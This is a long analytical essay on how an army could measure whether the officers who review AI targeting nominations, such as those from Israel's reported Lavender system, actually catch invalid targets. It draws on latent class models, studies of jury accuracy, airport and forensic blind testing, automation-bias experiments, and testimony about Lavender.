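Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Another study had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria. It found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the model's estimates.

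An army could try this with two operators reviewing nominations from two districts, or high-scoring and low-scoring nominations. It would be hard to meet the requirement that each operator's error rates stay the same in both groups. Low-scoring nominations probably include more borderline cases, so operators would make more mistakes on them for reasons unrelated to π (the spectrum effect).

Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Every solution has a counterpart with the two classes swapped, in which careful reviewers appear to be wrong nearly every time. Hui and Walter choose between the two solutions by assuming that the established test is better than chance. An analyst who assumed this about operators would be assuming part of what the study is meant to find out. When the numbers of equations and unknowns match exactly, no equation is left over to test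 the model's assumptions.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

The most important of those assumptions is conditional independence. Among invalid nominations, the probability that one reviewer misses a case must not depend on whether another missed it, and the same must hold for wrongly rejecting valid ones. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less reasonable for two operators who read the same file and see the same software score, because they are more like two people looking at one X-ray.

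In the worst case, both reviewers ignore the file and go by the score. Suppose that each rejects the 50 lowest-scoring nominations out of 1,000. The software happens to be wrong about those 50 people, who all belong to the armed group, while the 100 invalid nominations have higher scores. The reviewers agree on every case and catch no invalid targets:

| | Truth | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
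| Invalid share, π | 10% | 5% |
| Catch rate of both reviewers, h | 0% | 100% |
| False-rejection rate of both reviewers, f | 5.6% | 0% |

Independent reviewers who sometimes made mistakes would sometimes disagree. These two never do, so the model's only solution, apart from the reverse in which both are always wrong, is that both are always right. But the estimate measures how well they recognise a low score, not an invalid target.

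Adding a competent third reviewer makes the problem worse. Suppose the third reviewer reads the files, catches 40 of the 100 invalid nominations and wrongly rejects nine of the 900 valid ones. The first two reviewers' perfect agreement still determines which nominations the model treats as invalid. The third reviewer rejects about 1% of that group and about 5% of the rest, so the model would rate the only competent reviewer as worse than chance. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied milder violations of the same assumption. When two of three observers made related errors, both appeared more accurate than they were and the third appeared less accurate.

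More reviewers help up to a point. With four, the model has six more equations than unknowns, and an analyst might notice that two reviewers agree more often than the model predicts. But if all four rely on the same false report, they can make the same mistake without producing any unusual pattern. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, proposed learning from cases on which child-abuse hotline workers appear to agree. They warn that agreement can come from shared errors or biases, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

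These failures also occur in practice. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, compared the models' estimates with the known truth in two studies. In one, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three questions about whether they had ever received a failing or very low grade, and researchers checked their answers against the university's records.

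| Test or question | Cases missed, according to the model | Cases actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 16% | 34% |
| Hearing test 2 | 24% | 38% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10% | 25% |
| "Did you ever receive a D or F?" (paraphrased) | 2% | 26% |
| "Did you ever receive a failing grade?" (paraphrased) | 45% | 59% |
| "What was your worst grade?" (paraphrased) | 1% | 25% |

The graduates' answers are the more worrying precedent, because someone who has forgotten a bad grade or would rather not admit to it will probably give a misleading answer each time. The model counted consistent denials as true and underestimated the misses on one question by a factor of more than 20. Its estimate of false alarms, which were rare in that study, was close to the truth.

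Spencer explains the bias with a result that John Uebersax published in 1988. The two hidden classes are the division of cases that best explains the answers, so the people or tests that gave those answers appear more accurate when judged against the classes than against the truth. Under fairly general conditions, the estimated error rates are therefore too low. In targeting, the classes might be "the file looks convincing" and "the file looks doubtful". An army could then report low error rates for operators who are good at telling these files apart, even if many of the convincing files are wrong.

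### Approvals in sequence

In real targeting, two people seldom review every nomination. When several people approve a target in turn, the second sees only what the first has passed. Nobody knows what the second would have thought of the nominations the first rejected, so the two can't be compared on those.

Suppose the first person is the operator from the decision table, who rejects 49 of 1,000 nominations and passes 951, of which 60 are invalid. The second person rejects ten of the 951. The log contains three totals (49, 10 and 941), which give two equations for five unknowns. Adding a second population, as Hui and Walter did, gives four equations for six unknowns. The log would be the same whether all ten of the second person's rejections were correct or the rejections were random and only about one was correct.

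The second person also usually knows that a colleague has already approved the target, and may reasonably give that some weight. But a second check gets its value from being independent. If two people each catch 40% of invalid nominations and err independently, 36 of 100 get past both. If the second person misses everything the first missed, 60 get past, the same as with one check. Any army that cites the number of signatures on a target, including Israel's if its approval chain works this way, would need to show that later signatories could and did disagree with earlier ones.

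An army could easily collect the missing half of the data by sending the second person a random sample of the first person's rejections, unmarked and mixed in with the approvals.

### Judges and juries

Criminal trials offer a useful comparison because the judge and jury hear the same case, reach separate opinions and seldom learn the truth. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used a survey by the National Center for State Courts, a US research organisation. It covered 290 criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. Judges reported what verdict they would have given without a jury:

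| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would convict | 17.6% | 64.1% |

They agreed in 77% of cases. Judges and juries who convicted at these rates but decided independently of the facts would have agreed in 62%, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. To estimate accuracy, Spencer first assumed that judge and jury are equally likely to be right, with probability p, and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

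p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives a p of 0.87. (A p of 0.13 also works, but would mean that juries are usually wrong.) A larger study of trials from the 1950s found 80% agreement, which implies an accuracy of 89%.

Spencer treats 87% as a ceiling on jury accuracy, because he thinks judges are probably at least as accurate as juries and the two tend to err on the same cases. If judges are ten percentage points more accurate, the estimate for juries drops to 82%. It also drops to 82% if shared errors and shared difficulties add 6.5 points to the rate of agreement.

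To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer added the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence, which were available for 271 of the trials. In his preferred model, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of the guilty ones. Judges would have convicted 37% of the first group and acquitted only 2% of the second. But small changes to the model's assumptions produced very different results:

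| | Preferred model | No direct link between guilt and ratings of the evidence | No direct link between guilt and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants who were not guilty | 28% | 15% | 94% |
| Not-guilty defendants whom juries convicted | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| Guilty defendants whom juries acquitted | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| Convicted defendants who were not guilty | 10% | 1% | 93% |

Spencer sensibly rejected the alternatives because they fitted the data significantly worse. But the data consisted only of opinions, and a model can fit opinions well while being wrong about guilt. The proportion of wrongly convicted defendants, which most people would care about most, ranged from 1% to 93%.

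Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair had earlier applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s, using the two crimes as the two populations. They estimated that judges would have convicted none of the innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate was almost useless even if judges made mistakes at the same rate on both crimes.

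The law firm Bennett & Bennett criticised Spencer's study from a criminal defence perspective, arguing that judges might pretend to agree with a jury's verdict, or pretend to disagree in order to look tough on crime. Their survey answers may therefore not be independent opinions. Spencer notes a related problem, that strong but misleading evidence can convince both judge and jury. He also concedes that the model's "guilty" class might mean that the defendant committed the crime or only that the evidence was strong enough to convict. A target's validity is ambiguous in the same way. The trials were also not a random sample, because Los Angeles and Washington were chosen for their high rates of hung juries. Spencer calls his estimates "no basis for action other than future studies".

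These problems would be worse in targeting. A judge and jury hear the defence challenge the prosecution's evidence, so they have a chance to discover if it is false. Operators who review the same nomination see only the case for attack, unless somebody has added evidence against the attack to the file.

### Random assignment

Another method assigns each nomination to a single operator at random. Two operators with enough cases will then receive about the same share of invalid nominations, so differences in their results must come from the operators. This method requires reliable findings on the approved targets, but not on the rejected ones.

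Suppose that operator A approves 950 of 1,000 nominations and investigators find that 76 of the approved targets, or 8%, were invalid. Operator B approves 900 of another 1,000, and 63 of those approved were invalid. If B had made the same decisions as A and then rejected 50 more at random, four of those 50 would have been invalid, leaving 72 invalid targets approved. B approved only 63, so B seems to be choosing whom to reject with some care.

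We can also put limits on the catch rates. Operator A approved 76 invalid nominations and rejected 50 of unknown status, so each operator received between 76 and 126 invalid ones. B therefore caught at least 13 of 76, or 17%, and at most 63 of 126, or 50%. An operator who rejected 10% at random would have caught about 10%, so B is not rubber-stamping, even though nobody has checked any rejections. A's catch rate could be between 0% and 40%, so A may be rubber-stamping.

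But with only 1,000 nominations each, the gap between 72 and 63 could easily be chance. With 10,000 each and the same rates, the gap between 720 and 630 would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

It is tempting to go further and conclude that A should become as strict as B. Chan and colleagues, whose study of radiologists came up earlier, object that people who make different decisions may differ in skill as well as strictness. The figures for A and B are compatible with either operator being the better judge, depending on how many invalid nominations each received:

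| Invalid nominations per 1,000 | A: h, f and d′ | B: h, f and d′ | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5%, 5%, 0 | 21%, 9%, 0.5 | B |
| 100 | 24%, 2.9%, 1.2 | 37%, 7%, 1.1 | About equal |
| 120 | 37%, 0.7%, 2.1 | 48%, 4.9%, 1.6 | A |

In the last row, B catches more invalid nominations than A only by wrongly rejecting far more valid ones. If A became equally strict, A would catch more than B. In the first row, A can't tell valid nominations from invalid ones at all, so greater strictness would only add random rejections.

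Chan and colleagues had unusually good data for testing whether people differ in skill. They used chest X-rays taken in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015, with 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists after exclusions. Hospitals usually gave each X-ray to whoever was on call, so the assignment was close to random. They checked this by testing whether patients' characteristics predicted which radiologist read their X-ray, and found only small imbalances.

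Doctors give antibiotics to patients they diagnose with pneumonia, after which it is often impossible to tell whether a patient really had it. Armies similarly lack information about whether the targets they reject were invalid. Patients with undiagnosed pneumonia tend to get worse, so the researchers counted a miss when someone sent home without a diagnosis received one within ten days. In targeting, a miss corresponds to approving an invalid target.

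If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis could prevent at most one miss and couldn't cause any, so the slope of the miss rate against the diagnosis rate would lie between −1 and 0. Chan and colleagues found a positive slope, meaning that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, which rules out equal skill. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists, the diagnosis rate ranged from 8.9% to 12.3% and the miss rate from 0.2% to 1.8%.

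The likely explanation is that less skilled radiologists diagnose more readily to avoid misses. In the researchers' model, the average radiologist regards a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false diagnosis, and skill accounts for 78% of the variation in patients' outcomes. Forcing all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could therefore do harm, because the less skilled need to diagnose more often to avoid misses. An army that set a standard rejection rate for all operators might cause similar harm.

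The slope test can show that operators differ in skill, but not that they are equally skilled. For A and B, the slope is (63 − 76)/(100 − 50) = −0.26, which is within the permitted range. The slope is the same in every row of the table, including rows where one operator is clearly better.

A comparison that suggests random choice can mislead in the same way. Chan and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and others, in which more lenient judges increased crime by about as much as if they had picked the extra defendants to release at random. That could mean judges are poor at recognising who is dangerous, but it could also happen if lenient and strict judges differ in skill. Likewise, if B had approved 72 invalid targets instead of 63, this would not have proved that B's extra rejections were random.

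In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) derive a condition under which random assignment would give exact answers, but describe the assumptions it needs as overly strong. Roughly, among cases with the same recorded features, those on which decision-makers differ must have the same mix of true statuses as the rest. For A and B, this means that the extra 50 rejections must contain the same share of invalid nominations as the whole pool. The formula would then put π at 13/50, or 26%, although the counts cap it at 12.6%. The assumption fails because B's extra rejections were selective. When it fails, Chen and colleagues recommend calculating bounds, like those for the two operators' catch rates.

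### What an army would have to record

Ordinary approval logs don't support any of these comparisons. An army would have to decide in advance to collect the following records:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every nomination, including withdrawn ones, with the file and score that each reviewer saw | Shows which evidence the reviewers shared |
| Each person's first decision, made before seeing anybody else's | Later agreement may only be deference |
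| Second opinions on random samples of both approvals and rejections | A sequence of approvals contains no second opinions on rejections |
| How each nomination reached its operator, including any swaps | Shows whether chance decided, or whether experienced operators got the difficult files |
| The standard for validity and any instructions on how many targets to approve | A change in either could look like a difference between operators |
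| What investigators found about each operator's approved targets, and from which sources | Comparisons between operators depend on these findings being equally reliable |

Most of this would take little extra work. Software could randomly assign nominations to the operators on duty without causing delays, and analysts could check afterwards that each operator had received a similar mix of scores and districts. Operators who work different shifts or cover different areas would need separate comparisons.

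The findings on approved targets are much harder to get, because a wrong approval doesn't come to light later the way a medical error can when a patient returns to hospital. Independent investigators would also have to check some rejections to tell which row of the table describes A and B. If they found that 24 of the 50 targets A rejected were invalid, each operator must have received about 100 invalid nominations, and the two would be about equally skilled. If they found that only four were invalid, A would be rubber-stamping.

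## Can test cases with known answers measure operators?

An army could write test files on people whose status is certain, put them in the operators' normal queue without telling them, and count how many of the invalid ones the operators reject. This method, called seeding, measures h and f without an audit of real decisions, which is useful because investigators may never learn the truth about a real nomination. Airports and crime laboratories already use seeding.

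### What a score can show

If membership of the armed group is again the standard and an operator rejects 30 of 50 seeded invalid cases, the best estimate of h is 60%, but at the usual 95% level the true figure could be from about 46% to 72%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 370 cases. Very poor performance can be detected with fewer cases. An operator who rejects none of 30 probably has an h below about 10%, because someone with an h of 10% would miss all 30 only 4% of the time.

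Testers also need to seed valid cases. Each operator in this table caught 30 of the 50 invalid ones:

| Valid cases rejected, out of 50 | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 60% | 0 | −0.3 |

The third operator rejects three-fifths of all files, which could be seen in the approval log even without valid test cases. But valid test cases also guard against a problem that can't be seen in any log. If every seeded file is invalid and looks slightly artificial, an operator can score 100% by rejecting whatever looks artificial, without judging membership. That operator would also reject valid files that the same testers wrote in the same style, so f would be high too.

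Once a test has measured h and f, the approval log can reveal the invalid share, through the same formula that corrects for auditors' mistakes:

π = (R − f)/(h − f)

For the operator in the earlier decision table, π is (0.049 − 0.01)/(0.40 − 0.01), or 10%. But this calculation assumes that seeded cases are as hard as real ones. If the test is so easy that the operator catches 80% of the seeded invalid cases, the formula gives a π of 4.9%. The army would then conclude that about 10 of every 1,000 nominations were invalid and got past the operator, when the true number is 60.

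### Threat images at airports

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many airports use threat image projection. The software adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener finds it. Regular feedback is meant to keep screeners motivated, and the extra threats are meant to counter the tendency to miss things that seldom appear. At many European airports, screeners who find too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

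*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of projected threats. Earlier studies had found rates of 80% to 90%. Fifty-one screeners then judged 600 of the airport's test images and considered 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no terrorist would put them, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

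Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The overstatement is limited, because even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. The scores may also be good enough for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats do better in a separate certification test.

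Finding a projected image is only part of stopping a weapon. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover inspectors had got weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 95% of attempts, according to Good Morning America. Those tests covered the equipment and procedures of the whole checkpoint, so their results are compatible with high scores for reading images. But they show that such a score would be a misleading measure of the whole system's performance.

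GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), by the office that audits US federal agencies, describes practical problems with testing airport screeners this way. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, may replace projected images that nearly everyone catches and reconsider those that many miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. The average score therefore depends partly on who chooses the images. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in the 2013 financial year. Some had new machines that couldn't run the projection software, and others had old machines that couldn't upload results automatically.

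The TSA also runs about 6,500 covert tests a year in which local officials send people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. TSA officials suspected that screeners had recognised the earlier tests, and some airports had trouble finding role players the screeners didn't know. The gap later narrowed, but Defense Daily reported that a 2019 follow-up still found that the testing office couldn't ensure the quality of its results.

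### Blind tests in crime laboratories

Crime laboratories test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. In a 1977 study, US laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on samples that looked like routine work than on announced tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center began sending its analysts disguised test cases in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects, prepares blood samples, drugs or fingerprints, and submits them through the police property room. By 2018 the center aimed for test cases to equal 5% of each section's workload.

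Analysts completed 901 test cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. Forty of these were second opinions on firearms that the analysts knew in advance were tests. They recognised 51 of the other 861, or 6%. The clues included handwriting on forms that was too neat for a police officer, a gun that one examiner recognised from the laboratory's own collection, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would put their hands. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses the analysts' explanations to disguise tests better, but Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward has made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

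The answer key can also be wrong. In one case an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample.

A perfect record can depend on what counts as an error. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 disguised cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they could also answer "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepted as satisfactory:

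| Truth | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 (69%) | 0 | 119 (31%) | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 (26%) | 0 | 106 (74%) | 143 |

The examiners made no false statements, but they ruled out only a quarter of the pairs that came from different guns. Many of their inconclusive answers may have been correct, because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. A targeting operator who sends a doubtful file back for more intelligence is giving a similar answer. The army should decide before the test whether returning a file counts as catching an invalid nomination, and it should track the file afterwards. An operator who approves the file when it comes back unchanged has not caught the invalid nomination.

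Testers can also record how hard each case is. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a study in which researchers measured the quality of 376 fingerprints from 144 Houston test cases to see whether it affected the examiners' conclusions.

### What a targeting queue would need

A test case must never lead to a strike. Houston's laboratory faces a milder version of this problem, because a fake fingerprint could end up in a national police database. It limits fingerprint tests to property and other non-violent crimes, for which its examiners search prints only in a local database. An army would need several independent safeguards. The person in the file should be fictitious, with a phone number that nobody uses. The software should remove the case as soon as the operator decides, and the systems that plan strikes should reject any file with a hidden test marker.

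The address is the hardest part of a test case to design. A real address endangers the people who live there if the safeguards fail, but anyone who checks a map could recognise the test from a made-up one. Testers could show the operator a real address but leave it out of the record that goes to later stages.

In other respects a target file is easier to fake than a suitcase. Riz à Porta and colleagues discuss composing whole X-ray images in advance so that testers can check them for flaws, but this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag. A targeting operator who sees only a file can't compare it with the person. Valid test cases could be based on fighters who have since died or whom the army has captured, with names and dates changed, and invalid ones on people whom investigators have cleared.

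The invalid cases should contain the kinds of error that the software really makes, such as confusing two people with the same name or missing that a phone has changed hands. An obvious mistake, such as nominating a small child, would test little of an operator's ability to catch these errors. Some real errors leave no trace in the file, for example when an informant has lied convincingly. If 40% of the software's errors were of this kind and testers seeded only errors with a visible clue, an operator who caught 60% of the seeded cases would catch only about 36% of the real ones. Testers could audit real nominations to find out how common each kind of error is, then weight their results accordingly.

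Seeding suits standards that depend on reading a file, such as membership or correct identity. It can't easily measure how well operators judge whether someone will be at the stated location when the weapon arrives, because a fictitious person has no actual location.

Operators will look for the tests, and someone who mistakes a real file for a test might approve it carelessly, believing that nobody will die. The army could ask operators to treat every file as real and to report any suspicion that it is a test only after they have decided. It should also have an outside team run the tests, since the TSA's experience suggests that local testers struggle to keep them secret.

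At Houston's rate of 5%, an operator who reviews 1,000 real nominations would see about 50 test cases. If half of these are invalid and the operator catches 15 of the 25, h could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. That range is too wide to rank individual operators, but combining the results of ten operators would give a fairly precise average.

The tests might also lead operators to catch more errors. If only 1% of real nominations are invalid, adding these 50 cases raises the invalid share of the queue to 3.3%, and the visual search experiments described earlier suggest that people reject more readily when there is more to find. Airports want this effect, and an army might welcome it too, but the army couldn't assume that the measured h would last after the tests stopped.

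### Replays and parallel review

An army that considers seeding too risky has two safer options. It can give operators old cases whose correct answers later became known, or have a second group of operators review current nominations without affecting operations.

| Method | Source of the truth | Risk to operations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | Testers wrote the case | A test case could reach planners | Cases may be unrealistic |
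| Replaying old cases | Later investigation | None, if kept off the live system | Known cases may be unusually easy |
| Parallel review | None without an audit | None | Reviewers know that nothing depends on them |

Old cases contain real software errors, but only those that somebody discovered, and these may be easier to recognise in the file than those nobody found. Testers would have to exclude operators who remember the original case and remove anything added to the file after the first decision.

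Replays let testers change one thing at a time, which isolates effects that an approval log can't. Testers could give two groups the same files, allowing one group 20 seconds per file and the other five minutes. If h is 20% in the first group and 60% in the second, while f is 1% in both, the short review time was preventing operators from recognising invalid targets. Testers could also hide the software's score from one group to measure how much seeing it sways operators towards approval.

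Parallel reviewers see current files with their real complications, but without an audit their decisions show only how often they disagree with the operators. Parallel reviewers are more useful for testing a new screen layout or a slower procedure before the army adopts it.

### Experiments on people and machine advice

Laboratory researchers can decide in advance when a machine will be wrong. Many study automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, right or wrong at random, and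 could change their answer.

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. The researchers' model estimated that, after AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25% and those with the most 16%. But the switching rate counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one the same as the reverse, so, like an approval rate, it can't separate d′ from bias.

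In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used the same task to gather what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

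Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. If a wrong recommendation corresponds to an invalid nomination, h was about 92% for cadets and 82% for the public.

The cadets may have been better at recognising bad advice, or just more reluctant to change their minds. They switched in 14% of all trials, compared with 23% for the public, and anyone who never switches has a perfect h. Telling the two explanations apart requires f, the share of correct recommendations that people rejected. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the groups didn't differ in this respect. But only about half of the recommendations were correct, so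 if the 44.4% is a share of all trials, cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues do not report d′ or bias, and neither can be calculated from these figures.

One result does suggest good judgement. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the matched public sample made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results, though they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and the public sample came from nine countries.

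*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two simulations in which a robot gave random feedback on people's identifications of enemies and civilian allies. Accuracy fell by about 20%. Because the feedback was random, following it could not have helped people tell the two apart. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than of an enemy, which suggests a bias against harming civilians.

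People can also make good software's results worse. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five earlier experiments in which people compared photographs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system, which had errors built in but was more than 90.5% accurate. People did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. Both errors matter in targeting, but an army would miss the problem if it checked only whether people did better with the software than without it.

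### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News identifies the aircraft as a British and an American fighter. The side that fired could establish that the targets were invalid because the aircraft and crews were its own or an ally's, so there could be no dispute about whether the dead had ties to an armed group.

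The British aircraft was a Tornado returning from the war on 23 March. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that, according to the British inquiry, the Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power, although the crew thought it was working. The inquiry also blamed the system's classification criteria, the rules for firing and the operators' training.

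The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

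The two errors are certain, but the error rate depends on what they are divided by:

| Compared with | Rate of friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| The nine missile engagements plus these two | 2 of 11, or 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft, "in the millions" | About 1 in a million, or less |

None of these is the share of errors that operators missed. Calculating h requires knowing how often the software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and how often the operators then held fire. If the software made this error twice, the operators caught none of the errors. If it made the error 20 times, they caught 18, or 90%, and if it made the error 200 times, they caught 99%. The public summary of the board's classified report gives no such count.

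Known errors can also support opposite conclusions. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, trusting the software contributed to the deaths. Without a count of the decisions that turned out well, these cases don't show whether operators usually improve on the software.

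### From tests to combat

In the aircraft experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. If only a tenth of real nominations are invalid, operators will probably be more willing to approve them, which lowers h even if d′ stays the same. A laboratory value of h may therefore not hold in combat. d′ should carry over better if operators have files as informative as in the experiments and as much time to read them.

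The share of invalid targets can also be high by design. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) that designers make software for finding underwater mines flag objects readily to avoid missing mines. In their experiment, they varied the software's false-alarm rate and told only some participants about the change. Targeting researchers could likewise test operators at several shares of invalid targets instead of only at 50%.

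Workload is harder to reproduce. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, about as long as some operators might spend on a handful of files in a 12-hour shift. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people looked for undersea threats with software that flagged possible targets. The software didn't improve performance when they were alert. When they were tired, it kept their detection from getting worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which approvals need a second look.

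The difference in stakes could make real operators better or worse than the cadets at recognising invalid targets. The cadets received a small course credit for completing the survey, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Real operators might take more care because a civilian could die, but they also face pressures to approve targets that none of these experiments simulated.

Adding test cases to a live queue avoids most of these differences, because operators think the cases are real and review them during their normal work. The main remaining doubt is whether the seeded errors resemble those the software makes. This matters most when operators do well, since operators who catch 45 of 50 obvious errors may still miss subtle ones. But if they catch none of 30 files with a plain contradiction on the first page, they are unlikely to be catching errors on the third page.

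## What do the reports on Lavender show about human review?

The Israeli military has published no test of the officers who reviewed Lavender's nominations. The public evidence about their work is testimony, most of it from one article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), written for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI that nominates people for assassination. The article doesn't name them and refers to some by a letter.

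According to the reports, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns what known members have in common and looks for the same features in everyone else. A person whose rating passes a threshold becomes a potential target. An officer (the operator) then accepts or rejects that person as a target.

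### Who said what

The officers' claims don't all have the same support:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers; one of them, B., said this was the peak and that the number kept changing |
| Staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found the software 90% accurate | "Sources", with no number given; B. repeated the 90% |
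| The operator spent about 20 seconds on each target | B., about his own work |
| The only check required was that the target was male | "Sources", with no number given; B. described the check |
| The army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran out of targets | B. |
| The army stopped assessing whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets | "Sources", with no number given; a source in an earlier Local Call report said the same |
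| Strikes hit homes when the target was out | Three officers who had witnessed such a case |

Much of this depends on B., a senior officer who joined a target operations room just after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He knew the 20-second check first-hand but described only his own habits. He defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so he doesn't sound like a hostile witness. People seldom invent stories that incriminate themselves, though an officer might exaggerate how mechanical the work was to shift the blame.

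The claims about minimal review concern junior militants. Another officer, who also defended the practice, told Abraham that it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior fighter. Before the war the army had put only senior figures on its list of people to kill at home, and officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After 7 October it added every member of Hamas's military wing.

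### When did the mass strikes happen?

The officers disagree about when the army bombed junior targets in large numbers. The timing matters because the rules for review reportedly changed during the same weeks.

| Time | What the officers said |
|---|---|
| First two weeks of the war | Officers entered several thousand people into systems that track targets to their homes, including Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October |
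| First week or two | The army bombed junior militants en masse and then stopped, mainly to save bombs (E.) |
| About two weeks in | After the sample, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically |
| "A few weeks later", as ground troops entered Gaza | Officers were tracking everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people (an unnamed officer) |
| By April 2024 | The army no longer mass-produced junior targets for strikes on homes |

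If E. is right, the mass strikes ended at about the time automatic approval began. Most junior targets would then have gone through the earlier review, which B. said included checks for mistakes by the software. If the other officer is right, the army tracked tens of thousands of people after it had relaxed the checks, though it may not have bombed all of them. The two may have served in different units, or E. may have misremembered the dates.

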